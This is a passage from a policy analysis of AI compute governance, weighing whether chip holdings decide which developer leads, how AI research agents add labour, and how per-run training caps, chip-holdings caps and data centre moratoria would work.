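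The advantage would be larger if small gains in data quality compounded over many rounds of the loop. A large owner could also finish each round sooner, because many copies of a model can generate data at once. Even then, the capped model might not be able to learn everything in the data. Ruiloba Portilla cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that models below a critical size cannot learn rare, complex tasks even from unlimited data.

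### AI agents as research labour

Inference can also replace some of the work of human researchers. An AI agent is a model that works in a loop, for example by writing code, running an experiment, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Epoch AI describes the simplest case, in which twice the inference compute runs twice as many copies of a model and produces twice the output. A developer can therefore use chips to add labour without training anything, which would help a large chip owner that had more capped experiments than its staff could handle.

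OpenAI's use of agents grew quickly in 2026. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises a later OpenAI report that put October's figure at 5.7 per researcher. The median researcher's daily usage was worth $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from just over $600 in mid-August.

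At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, $2,400 would rent roughly 33 to 67 H100s for a day. The agents probably use fewer chips than that, since OpenAI's prices may include a profit. At 33 to 67 chips per researcher, agents for 1,000 researchers would need 33,000 to 67,000 H100s, or 2% to 4% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The laboratory with 10,000 chips could supply only 75 to 150 researchers, even if it left no research chips for experiments. A small fleet can produce longer answers to a single problem, but it cannot supply research labour on this scale.

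It is harder to tell how much research the agents do. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (The Next Web) reports on Anthropic's use of its own models. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) covers a broader measure that the company published in September. The Rundown AI gives more details of that measure, as well as OpenAI's task success rates.

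| Measure | Earlier result | Latest result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude at Anthropic | Low single digits, February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Code is only part of research |
| R&D work led by Claude at Anthropic | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Claude supplied some of the ratings |
| Two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finished without help | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 | The mix of tasks changed |
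| Four-to-eight-hour tasks that they finished without help | 13%, March 2026 | 35%, October 2026 | The mix of tasks changed |

Anthropic counts Claude as "leading" a task if it completed most of the task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The company weighted tasks by the time a person would need to do them. Its figures are not comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI measured success only on the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents.

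Estimates of the effect on productivity are more subjective. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without any AI. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team for three months' access to frontier agents. That suggests 60 people with agents are worth at least as much as 100 without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. Both surveys asked about hypothetical situations, and people may be poor judges of their own productivity.

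The most useful evidence comes from outside the companies. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, noted in July that published examples of AI-led research are mostly successes, so they are weak evidence about the typical case. It also noted that faster progress shows up in capability measurements only after a new model exists. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Rundown AI, METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative. The result also might not apply to research with less clearly defined goals.

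Agents are still much better at some parts of research than at others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. OpenAI's September report found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of agents' output. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

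Inventing new methods seems to be the hardest part. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to match a recent human-invented training technique that the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time on experiments, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the technique's performance improvement. This early version of the test covered just one technique, though the NanoGPT results described earlier support the same conclusion.

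This seems to be changing. Interviewees at OpenAI said the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key pre-training insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

More chips therefore already let an owner do more engineering work, such as writing code and monitoring experiments, but they do not yet reliably lead to more good ideas. OpenAI expects computing to become a more important bottleneck as others disappear. An owner with many chips can run more agents and more experiments at the same time, while an owner with few must choose between them. Of the three uses of inference, research labour therefore gives an owner with many chips the most lasting advantage, and better agents would increase it.

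### Why MIRI's draft restricts training

Scher and colleagues chose to restrict training because controls on inference would require "more invasive measures". With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than inference. Inspectors could therefore limit a data centre to inference by requiring slow network cables, but they would not learn from this what the models were working on. A request to improve a training method may look like any other programming request, so inspectors would probably have to examine what users ask for and what the models produce. Ord adds that developers can spread inference across many smaller data centres, which would make it harder for governments to monitor.

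Leaving inference uncapped is reasonable only if existing models cannot do much of the research themselves. Scher and colleagues say that once an AI can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control both training and inference. They judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously have that ability. Evidence from 2026 makes this judgement doubtful for newer models, although people still set the direction of research. Since the draft leaves existing models in use, delaying it would let developers keep more capable research agents.

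The draft's separate ban on research into better AI methods would still apply to research done by agents. But Scher and colleagues expect to enforce that ban partly by interviewing researchers and monitoring their employment, which is practical because top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. If a few people with many chips can direct thousands of agents, inspectors could know where every leading researcher works and still miss most of the research.

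## Whether chip holdings decide who leads

If nothing outweighs the advantage of a larger fleet, as Premise 4 holds, the developers with the most chips should have the best models. But the idea that chip holdings "decide" who leads can mean several things, and the evidence for them differs a lot:

- Holdings are necessary for leading if no developer can lead without a large fleet.
- Holdings are sufficient for leading if the developer with the largest fleet will lead whatever else it lacks.
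- Holdings are contributory if more chips improve a developer's chances, but other advantages can make up for having fewer.

Premise 4 requires chip holdings to be sufficient for leading. If they are only necessary, a small laboratory cannot take the lead, but chip holdings do not determine which of the large developers does.

### The largest American developers

The table sets Epoch AI's scores on its Capabilities Index from May 2026 beside its estimates of the same developers' fleets five months earlier.

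| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Best score, May 2026 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 159.4 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 156.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 156.2 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Meta | 1.0 million | 155.1 | Muse Spark |

The four developers rank in the same order by chip holdings and by model score. If chips made no difference, the chance of an exact match would be 1 in 24, so the match looks like fair evidence that holdings matter. But it depends on very small differences in score, and the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.7, 153.1 to 164.1, covers the scores of all four models.

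The table also leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April without an official score on the index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates its score at 161, which would move Anthropic from third place to first. A random ordering of the four companies would then match their ranking by chip holdings at least as well in 9 of 24 cases. Four companies are too few to show much either way.

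Anthropic built Mythos Preview with considerably less computing power than OpenAI had. Its chip fleet was about two-thirds the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI cites reports that its cloud computing bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by February 2026, so most of the work on it was probably done in the period these figures cover.

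Anthropic also set a record of 174 in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it, Epoch AI reported that month in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* This result is weaker evidence against Premise 4, because Anthropic's chip fleet may have caught up with OpenAI's by then.

Meta had about a million H100-equivalents but did not lead: its model Muse Spark was 4.2 points behind the top score in the table. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap is a little under four months of progress. However, the estimate of Meta's chip holdings is one of the least certain. Meta also made frontier models a priority only in late 2025, so its AI laboratory may not have had the chips long enough to benefit from them.

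SpaceXAI's models provide better evidence that computing power alone does not secure a lead. Epoch AI estimates that the company's Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and gives it a score of 138.7. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released a month earlier, scored 139.3 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, almost 90 times less. R1's advantage probably came from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, then a new method. Later in 2025, GPT-5 scored 2.6 points more than Grok 4 with perhaps an eighth of the training compute, although Epoch AI calls both compute figures speculative. These comparisons cover training runs rather than whole fleets, but only a developer with a very large fleet could have trained Grok 3.

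Even a perfect correlation between chip holdings and model scores would not prove that chips produce good models, because developers also use the revenue from good models to buy computing capacity. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. It then agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year for capacity, more than it had spent on computing in 2025. A developer with weaker models may earn more by renting out its chips than by using them.

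### The United States and China

The computing gap between the United States and China is much wider than the gaps between American companies. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of total capacity and China 12%, or about six to one. Dan Wang puts the ratio at seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one. The gap between individual American and Chinese companies can be larger still. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

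Since final training runs take only a small share of a developer's computing power, a Chinese company can match a single American run. But RAND points out that American companies can use their larger total computing power to try more approaches and serve more customers.

No Chinese model has held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023. Epoch AI found that, as of early 2026, Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Z.ai fits this pattern, although it had less than a tenth of Anthropic's computing budget. Its GLM-5.1 model scored 149.9 in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 reached 150.

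Estimates for newer models depend on what they measure. scaling01 finds that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index weighted towards programming and agent tasks. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind in April. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. Kimi K3 beat every American model at designing web pages, but UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks.

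All these figures measure how long ago American models reached the level that Chinese models have now. scaling01 also estimated how long Chinese developers would need to match Mythos Preview, with central estimates of 8.6 months for Moonshot and 8.8 months for Z.ai. Expert estimates are similar. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Wang estimates six to nine months.

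A seven-month lag is short for such a large gap in compute. If developers shared nothing, a developer with a tenth of the compute would be about 20 months behind, according to the lag equation. The spread of ideas probably explains part of the difference between the two lags. Chinese developers also differ from American ones in revenue, pay and much else, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of chips.

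Chinese executives describe limited computing power as a serious constraint. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described shortages. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, says that limited access to computing and capital has helped push Chinese companies towards more efficient models.

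### Forethought's nine-to-one argument

Parrack (2026) makes the most developed case that computing power matters more than the current lead, in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for Forethought. Parrack asks whether the United States could run AI research below its maximum speed without falling behind China, for example by limiting the computing power that laboratories spend on it, while continuing to deploy AI. Parrack concludes that it probably could, because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power, rather than a research lead of a few months.

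Parrack argues that more chips speed up research by letting a laboratory run more experiments in parallel and more AI researchers. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

These two numbers imply that research speed grows with roughly the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. At that rate, a single project that could use the full nine-to-one advantage would do research about three times as fast.

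Compute not used for research can run AI workers in the economy or the military. If China put half its compute into research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for every 0.5 units China had left, a ratio of 17 to one. This assumes that American companies together match China's research compute. If five companies each matched it, the ratio would fall to 13 to one.

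Parrack considers three objections: China might pool its computing while American companies stay divided, export controls might fail while the United States slows down, and the United States might accidentally lose its lead.

Pooling chips could make a large difference. If China had put every chip its companies owned at the end of 2025 into one project, OpenAI's advantage would have been only 1.7 to one, and OpenAI's research would have been about 1.3 times as fast under the square-root rule. The nine-to-one ratio is therefore a poor guide to a race between one American project and one Chinese project, unless American companies also pool their chips. In practice, China needs many of its chips for other work.

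Export controls matter because they keep the ratio of American to Chinese chip holdings high. Feith cites an estimate that in 2026 Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, will remain behind the frontier through 2028. Smuggling, foreign cloud services and legal imports therefore look like faster ways for China to narrow the gap than domestic production.

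On the risk of losing the lead by accident, Parrack suggests that the United States could set its research spending at twice China's and still extend its lead. Under the square-root rule, US research would then be about 1.4 times as fast as China's. Parrack also argues that the present lead is worth little if China can take it by stealing models or methods, and that a slower pace would give laboratories time to improve their security.

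### How followers keep up

A developer with few chips can try to find better methods than its rivals, copy their methods, or train on their models' output. Epoch AI concludes that even all three together probably could not make up for having a tenth of its rivals' computing power.

A shortage of chips encourages efficient methods, and DeepSeek has produced several. But companies with more chips can test more ideas, and many of the best-known advances, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

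Other groups can copy an AI advance quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers released their own reasoning models within months, some using several times less training compute.

However, large developers read their smaller rivals' papers too, so publication helps both sides. A copied method may need a new training run of perhaps three months, during which the leader moves further ahead. MiniMax and Z.ai have large experiment budgets, which suggests that copying has not removed the need to experiment.

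Researchers who change jobs also carry ideas in both directions, but the best-funded companies have an advantage in hiring. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Wang writes that Chinese researchers go to the United States partly because they can use much more computing there. This complicates Premise 4, which weighs chips against advantages such as better researchers, because a large chip fleet may help attract those researchers.

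Distillation from rivals' models seems to help followers most. Epoch AI guesses that it can cut the compute they need several-fold, though probably not tenfold. In one experiment, researchers trained smaller models on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%. A model with 1.5 billion scored only 33.8%.

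Distillation on this scale takes little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's output. It lists stopping this among the things the United States must do to keep its lead until 2028, though Anthropic would also benefit commercially. A leader can also protect itself by restricting access to its best models.

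### What a per-run cap changes

Chinese developers give some idea of how followers might fare with runs of limited size. Epoch AI's data include several of their models with similar amounts of training compute:

| Model | Release | Training FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated version | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 |
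| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Their scores rose by six points in eight months, or about nine points a year, while the frontier rose by 14. Capabilities can evidently keep improving for some time without much larger training runs. But these developers could learn from American models produced by larger runs. If a cap applied to everyone, there would be no new models of that kind, and followers might improve more slowly.

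Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies alone would slow Chinese companies too, because the Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse methods to steal.

A cap would still make it easier for followers to use what they learn. Today, a developer that learns a rival's method may lack the chips to apply it in a run of the same size. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the laboratory with 10,000 chips could complete a full-size run on half of them in about a week rather than three months. Anyone who joined it from a larger company would bring methods already tested at the permitted size.

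Distillation would also become easier in one respect. The leader's new models would come from runs no larger than the follower's, so the student would not have to be much smaller than its teacher. MIRI's limit on post-training would hardly restrict this, since training a 90-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly half of what the draft permits.

A per-run cap would make a lead worth less. Without a cap, training runs double in size about every six months and methods improve about threefold a year, so a seven-month lead is worth about 4.3 times as much training compute. If a cap stops runs from growing, only better methods contribute to the lead. At improvement rates of 1.57-fold to threefold a year, the same seven months are worth 1.3 to 1.9 times as much compute.

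These figures depend on ideas continuing to spread as they do now, and a cap would give the leader a reason to prevent that. Each leak would harm the leader more if a rival could use the leaked method to train a model as large as the leader's with only a few hundred chips. A company that had run thousands of full-size experiments could stop publishing, keep its strongest models for internal use and restrict what departing staff take with them.

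If developers shared nothing, the 20-month lead of a developer with ten times the compute would be equivalent to 2.1 to 6.2 times the training compute, even under a cap. Complete secrecy could therefore cancel the cap's benefit for followers, but it is unlikely while companies sell access to their models and researchers change jobs.

The approval rules in MIRI's draft would make secrecy even harder. The leader could hide the results of its smaller experiments, but it could not use a new method in a large run without revealing it to the inspectors. Rivals might then learn of the method, depending on how well the inspectors kept commercial secrets.

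### Which claim survives

Without a cap, large chip holdings help a developer lead but clearly don't guarantee it. Anthropic competed for the lead with between 40% and 70% of OpenAI's computing power, so other advantages can outweigh a gap of that size. No developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power has held the top overall score, although some have led on particular tasks. A developer therefore seems to need a large fleet to lead overall, but not necessarily the largest.

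With a cap of 10^24 FLOP per training run, a developer probably would not need a large fleet of chips to lead. A few hundred chips could train the largest permitted model in three months, and many past innovations took little computing to develop. A small laboratory with one very good idea might take the lead, at least until others copied it. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would help small developers much less, because they could not finish runs of that size quickly.

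Chip holdings would still help a developer lead under either cap, because a larger fleet could run more experiments and more AI agents. The agents could eventually make holdings nearly sufficient for leading. If they learned to do the work that companies now compete to hire researchers for, a developer could make up for weaker staff by using more chips. Epoch AI expects that running more of the best AI systems on research could widen the gap between developers even if their shares of computing stayed the same. For now, people still choose the direction of research, and Premise 4 is too strong.

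## Capping the total chips one developer may hold

Under a per-run cap, a developer with a large fleet of chips can still run more experiments and more AI agents than its rivals. A holdings cap would limit the total chip capacity that one developer may own or use. No government appears to have set such a cap, and the best-known proposals for AI agreements do not include one. Its effect would depend on what it counts, whom it treats as a single holder and how low governments set it.

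### What a holdings cap could count

Barnett describes two kinds of limit. A hardware cap restricts the combined speed of the AI chips that one actor may own and use. For example, a limit of 5 × 10^15 FLOP per second would allow five Nvidia H100s or 16 of the older A100s. A FLOP cap restricts the total operations an actor may perform in a given period. Barnett's example is 10^21 FLOP a month, slightly more than one H100 performs at 35% utilisation. The regulator could renew the monthly budget automatically, or only after an audit confirmed that the actor had not used it for prohibited work.

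A hardware cap can apply to the chips a developer owns or to the chips it uses, which gives three designs in all.

| Design | What counts | How a regulator could check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership cap | Chips that the developer or its parent company owns | Chip registry | Misses rented chips |
| Use cap | All chips available to the developer, owned or rented | Chip registry and rental contracts | Better utilisation gives more computing from the same chips |
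| FLOP cap | Operations performed each month | Meters on the chips, or a central cloud that allocates computing | A larger fleet can finish the same work sooner |

The last two gaps can be large. Under a use cap, a developer that raised its utilisation from 35% to 50% would get 43% more computing without adding a chip. A FLOP cap would prevent this because it counts the work done, but a developer with more chips could still finish its allowed work sooner. If the monthly budget equalled what 500,000 H100s perform at 35% utilisation, about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have used it up in under nine days. It would have had its results three weeks before a developer with 500,000 chips, which is valuable when each experiment depends on the last.

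A FLOP cap is also harder to enforce than a cap on chips. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, describes chips that perform a licensed amount of computing and then stop until a regulator renews permission. Scher and colleagues think secure controls of this general kind would take two to five years to develop, although weaker versions might be ready within months. Inspectors could start counting chips much sooner.

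Any cap on a developer's total chips needs a common unit for different types of chip. Scher and colleagues multiply a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit, so it gets the same rating at either precision.

### Who counts as one holder

An ownership cap would barely affect OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, because they rent nearly all their chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI that owned most of the chips it used, and SpaceX has since bought it. If the law limited each owner to 500,000 H100-equivalents, OpenAI could rent as many chips as before from four cloud companies instead of three. The cap would mainly restrict the cloud companies.

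A use cap avoids this problem but raises others, which Epoch AI faced when estimating each developer's fleet for its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Cloud companies also run developers' models for their own customers. Microsoft's chips for running OpenAI's models may equal as much as 25% of OpenAI's own fleet, and Epoch AI thinks its figure for OpenAI probably leaves them out. The equivalent chips for Anthropic make up about 10% of its total, and Epoch AI includes them because Anthropic pays for them.

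| What counts at the end of 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned by the company or its parent | Very few | Very few | About 5 million |
| Chips the laboratory itself directs | 1.7 million | 1.1 million | 1.6 million |
| The same, plus cloud companies' chips running its models | Up to 2.2 million | 1.2 million | 1.6 million or more |

The middle row seems the best basis for a cap meant to limit research, because a developer may be unable to move a cloud company's chips to its own experiments. But a developer that reached its limit could still buy the output of those chips. OpenAI, for example, could pay Microsoft to run OpenAI's models as research agents, and their computing would count towards Microsoft's total. A use cap would therefore have to count large purchases of inference as well as rented chips.

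Google and Meta present the opposite difficulty, because their chips also run businesses such as advertising. Epoch AI tries to exclude those chips but admits that the division is unclear, since some of DeepMind's research may support Google's other products. The two parent companies own roughly a third of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI is not sure that their laboratories use even half of that share. If a cap covered only the laboratories, Google could keep several million chips in its other businesses and move some of them into research when inspectors were not checking.

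The law could instead count all chips under common control. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a US Senate bill, uses similar wording to decide which buildings form one data centre. It counts neighbouring buildings together even if different companies own or operate them, provided that one company controls the other or the same parent controls both. A chip cap with this rule would add the chips of Google's advertising and cloud businesses to DeepMind's total. To be fair to cloud companies, the regulator would then have to count the chips they rent out towards the tenant's total instead of theirs, as Epoch AI does.

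### A limit of 500,000 chips

A use cap of 500,000 H100-equivalents would have restricted all five leading developers at the end of 2025. Even the low estimate for SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, was 551,000. OpenAI would have had to give up 71% of its chips and SpaceXAI 19%. Together, the five would have given up about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, or 59% of their combined capacity.

A cap of 500,000 H100s would leave the largest developers with equal numbers of chips, but each could still do a lot of research. At 35% utilisation and with half its chips on research, a developer at the cap could perform about 2,700 runs of 10^24 FLOP a year, while a laboratory with 10,000 chips could perform 55. The largest developer would have 50 times as many chips as the smaller laboratory, down from 174 times.

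The cap would reduce a developer's research by less than it reduces its chips, because each extra experiment adds less than the one before. In the earlier bell-curve model, cutting OpenAI's runs from 9,500 to 2,700 lowers the quality of its best idea only from 3.8 to 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. The effect is larger under the square-root rule implied by Parrack's figures, which slows OpenAI's research to a little over half its former speed. In both cases, a small laboratory would still be well behind the five.

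The 3.6 million chips would also still exist. Other companies could rent them, and there would be enough for seven new developers at the full limit. The world's stock at the end of 2025, about 20 million H100-equivalents, would be enough for 40. A holdings cap by itself therefore divides computing more evenly without reducing the total. People who worry about concentrated power would welcome this, but supporters of per-run caps might not want 40 companies running 2,700 experiments each. To slow research overall, governments would also have to limit the total stock or how much of it anyone may use for research.

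### A limit of 18,000 chips

Suppose a government wanted to hold each developer to 100 full-size runs a year. With the same assumptions,

limit = (100 × 10^24) ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 3.15 × 10^7 × 0.5) ≈ 18,300 H100-equivalents

The cap would be about 1% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. It would nearly close the gap with the smaller laboratory, whose 10,000 chips would be more than half the legal maximum. The best of 100 ideas would be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.3 for the best of 55.

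But 18,300 chips are far too few to serve today's users. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI serves around a billion users. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used half of its fleet, about 870,000 H100-equivalents, for inference. The table is based on the assumption that the number of users a developer can serve is proportional to its inference chips.

| Limit (H100-equivalents) | Runs of 10^24 FLOP with half the chips | Users served with the other half | Runs if all chips go to research |
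|---|---|---|---|
| None (OpenAI, end of 2025) | 9,500 | 1 billion | 19,000 |
| 500,000 | 2,700 | 290 million | 5,500 |
| 18,300 | 100 | 10 million | 200 |

The user figures are probably too low, because OpenAI's fleet averaged only about half its year-end size during 2025. Doubling them would not change the conclusion. The computing needed for inference also falls quickly, and a model trained under a cap of 10^24 FLOP would be small enough to run with little computing. But reasoning models and agents use far more computing per person than the chatbots of a few years ago, so many users would want more than they had in 2025.

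A single limit on all chips cannot be both low enough to restrict experiments and high enough for a popular service. A limit of 870,000 chips would let OpenAI serve its users but leave it no chips for research. A rival without customers could use all 870,000 for experiments, giving it as much research computing as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The cap would reward developers for neglecting their customers, and those with many customers would be under constant pressure to provide slower service or shorter answers.

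A developer could separate research from service to customers by licensing its models to other companies, which would run them on chips that count towards their own limits. At a limit of 500,000 chips, two such companies could provide 870,000. At a limit of 18,300, it would take 48 companies, and each would need a copy of the model, which would make theft much easier. Licensing would also let the developer put all its own chips into research, raising its runs from 100 to 200. Without such licensing, a regulator would have to count research computing separately from service to customers, which inspectors cannot do just by counting chips.

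### What existing proposals limit

MIRI's draft agreement contains many of the rules that a holdings cap would need. Within 120 days, governments would have to gather all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and submit a register of their location, type, quantity and connections, which they would update every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the coalition's technical body, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

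The register would show inspectors how many chips exist and where they are, but the draft does not require it to list who rents them. This information would be enough for MIRI's purpose of stopping illegal training, but not for a use cap. The draft allows private ownership of large data centres and does not limit how many a company may have. Scher and colleagues considered the view that keeping the chips is too risky, since a country that broke the agreement could quickly start building superintelligence. If governments dismantled the chips and their supply chain, rebuilding might take a decade or more. MIRI still chose the milder rule, partly to preserve the safe use of existing models.

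The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, proposes a limit that sounds stricter but has the same gap. It would make it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, but a company could own any number of chips if all of them were monitored (*But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*).

Aguirre's proposal comes closer to a cap on total chips because it limits speed as well as size. It would prohibit any AI system that takes more than 10^27 FLOP to train or runs faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. The speed limit equals about 290,000 H100s at 35% utilisation. It applies to each system separately, so OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have run six systems at full speed simultaneously, and a bigger fleet could run more.

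The speed limit could still affect AI research agents, because Aguirre's definition covers connected networks, and agents that pass work to one another would probably count as one system. But the limit is 10^20 FLOP per second, and a small model with 90 billion parameters needs about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so one system could run about 11 million agents, each writing 50 tokens a second. A developer would run out of useful work for its agents long before reaching the limit.

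Aguirre's way of counting training computation also leaves out most research. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* count the training of teacher models used in distillation, which the European Commission leaves out, but not trial models that people choose to discard. But companies would have to report all the computation performed on their hardware. A regulator could use those reports to cap each owner's total FLOP, although it would again need to know who was renting the chips.

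Other proposals target companies or the supply of chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for regulating the businesses that develop frontier AI, with rules that might apply once a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a certain amount. Passing that threshold would trigger duties but would not limit the spending. One advantage is that a company could not escape the rules by dividing its work into many small models.

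BlueDot Impact's *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?* mentions limits on how many chips are produced each year. It also mentions national reserves, in which a government would buy chips and lease them out under its own conditions. A production limit would slow growth in the total number of chips, but the richest developers could still buy most of them. A government with a large enough reserve could give every developer the same share.

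Competition policy offers a different reason to act. AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) describes computing power as monopolised at key points in the supply chain, which gives cloud companies an incentive to protect their dominant position. An ownership cap addresses this concern better than it addresses the objection to per-run caps. Breaking up Google's holdings would give developers more cloud companies to rent from, but they could still rent as many chips as they could afford. A competition authority might also make cloud companies separate from their AI laboratories. DeepMind would then have to rent its chips, which would make its use of them easier to count but would not limit it.

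### Halting new data centres

The proposals with the most political support would stop data centre construction. Senator Sanders introduced the Senate's moratorium bill in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version with nine cosponsors in June (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The Senate bill would forbid building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes laws on the safety of AI products, the sharing of AI's economic gains, electricity bills and the environment. It would also ban exporting chips for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder for American companies to expand abroad instead.

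Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that a group of current and incoming House members urged passage of the bill after the midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses in the next Congress. Some Republicans also want a halt. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley called for a national moratorium in November. It quotes the economist Matt Hasan, who agrees that data centres should not raise other people's electricity bills but calls a national halt blunt and economically costly.

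In July 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced a halt of up to a year on large new data centres, the first in any state (ABC7 San Francisco, *New York to impose country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). The threshold is 50 megawatts, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026), which also counts 14 state legislatures with bills to restrict construction. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

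At the power efficiency of OpenAI's fleet, 50 megawatts can run roughly 46,000 H100-equivalents. The Senate bill sets its threshold at 20 megawatts, enough for about 18,000, though it also covers smaller sites that develop or run AI models "at scale". These thresholds apply to individual buildings, and a developer can have any number of existing buildings.

A construction halt would therefore freeze the total number of chips without redistributing them. OpenAI would keep its fleet, and a smaller laboratory could no longer catch up by building. It could only outbid others for existing chips, which would become more expensive as demand grew. A smaller developer's lag lengthens when fleets stop growing, so a halt could strengthen the advantage that a holdings cap is meant to remove.

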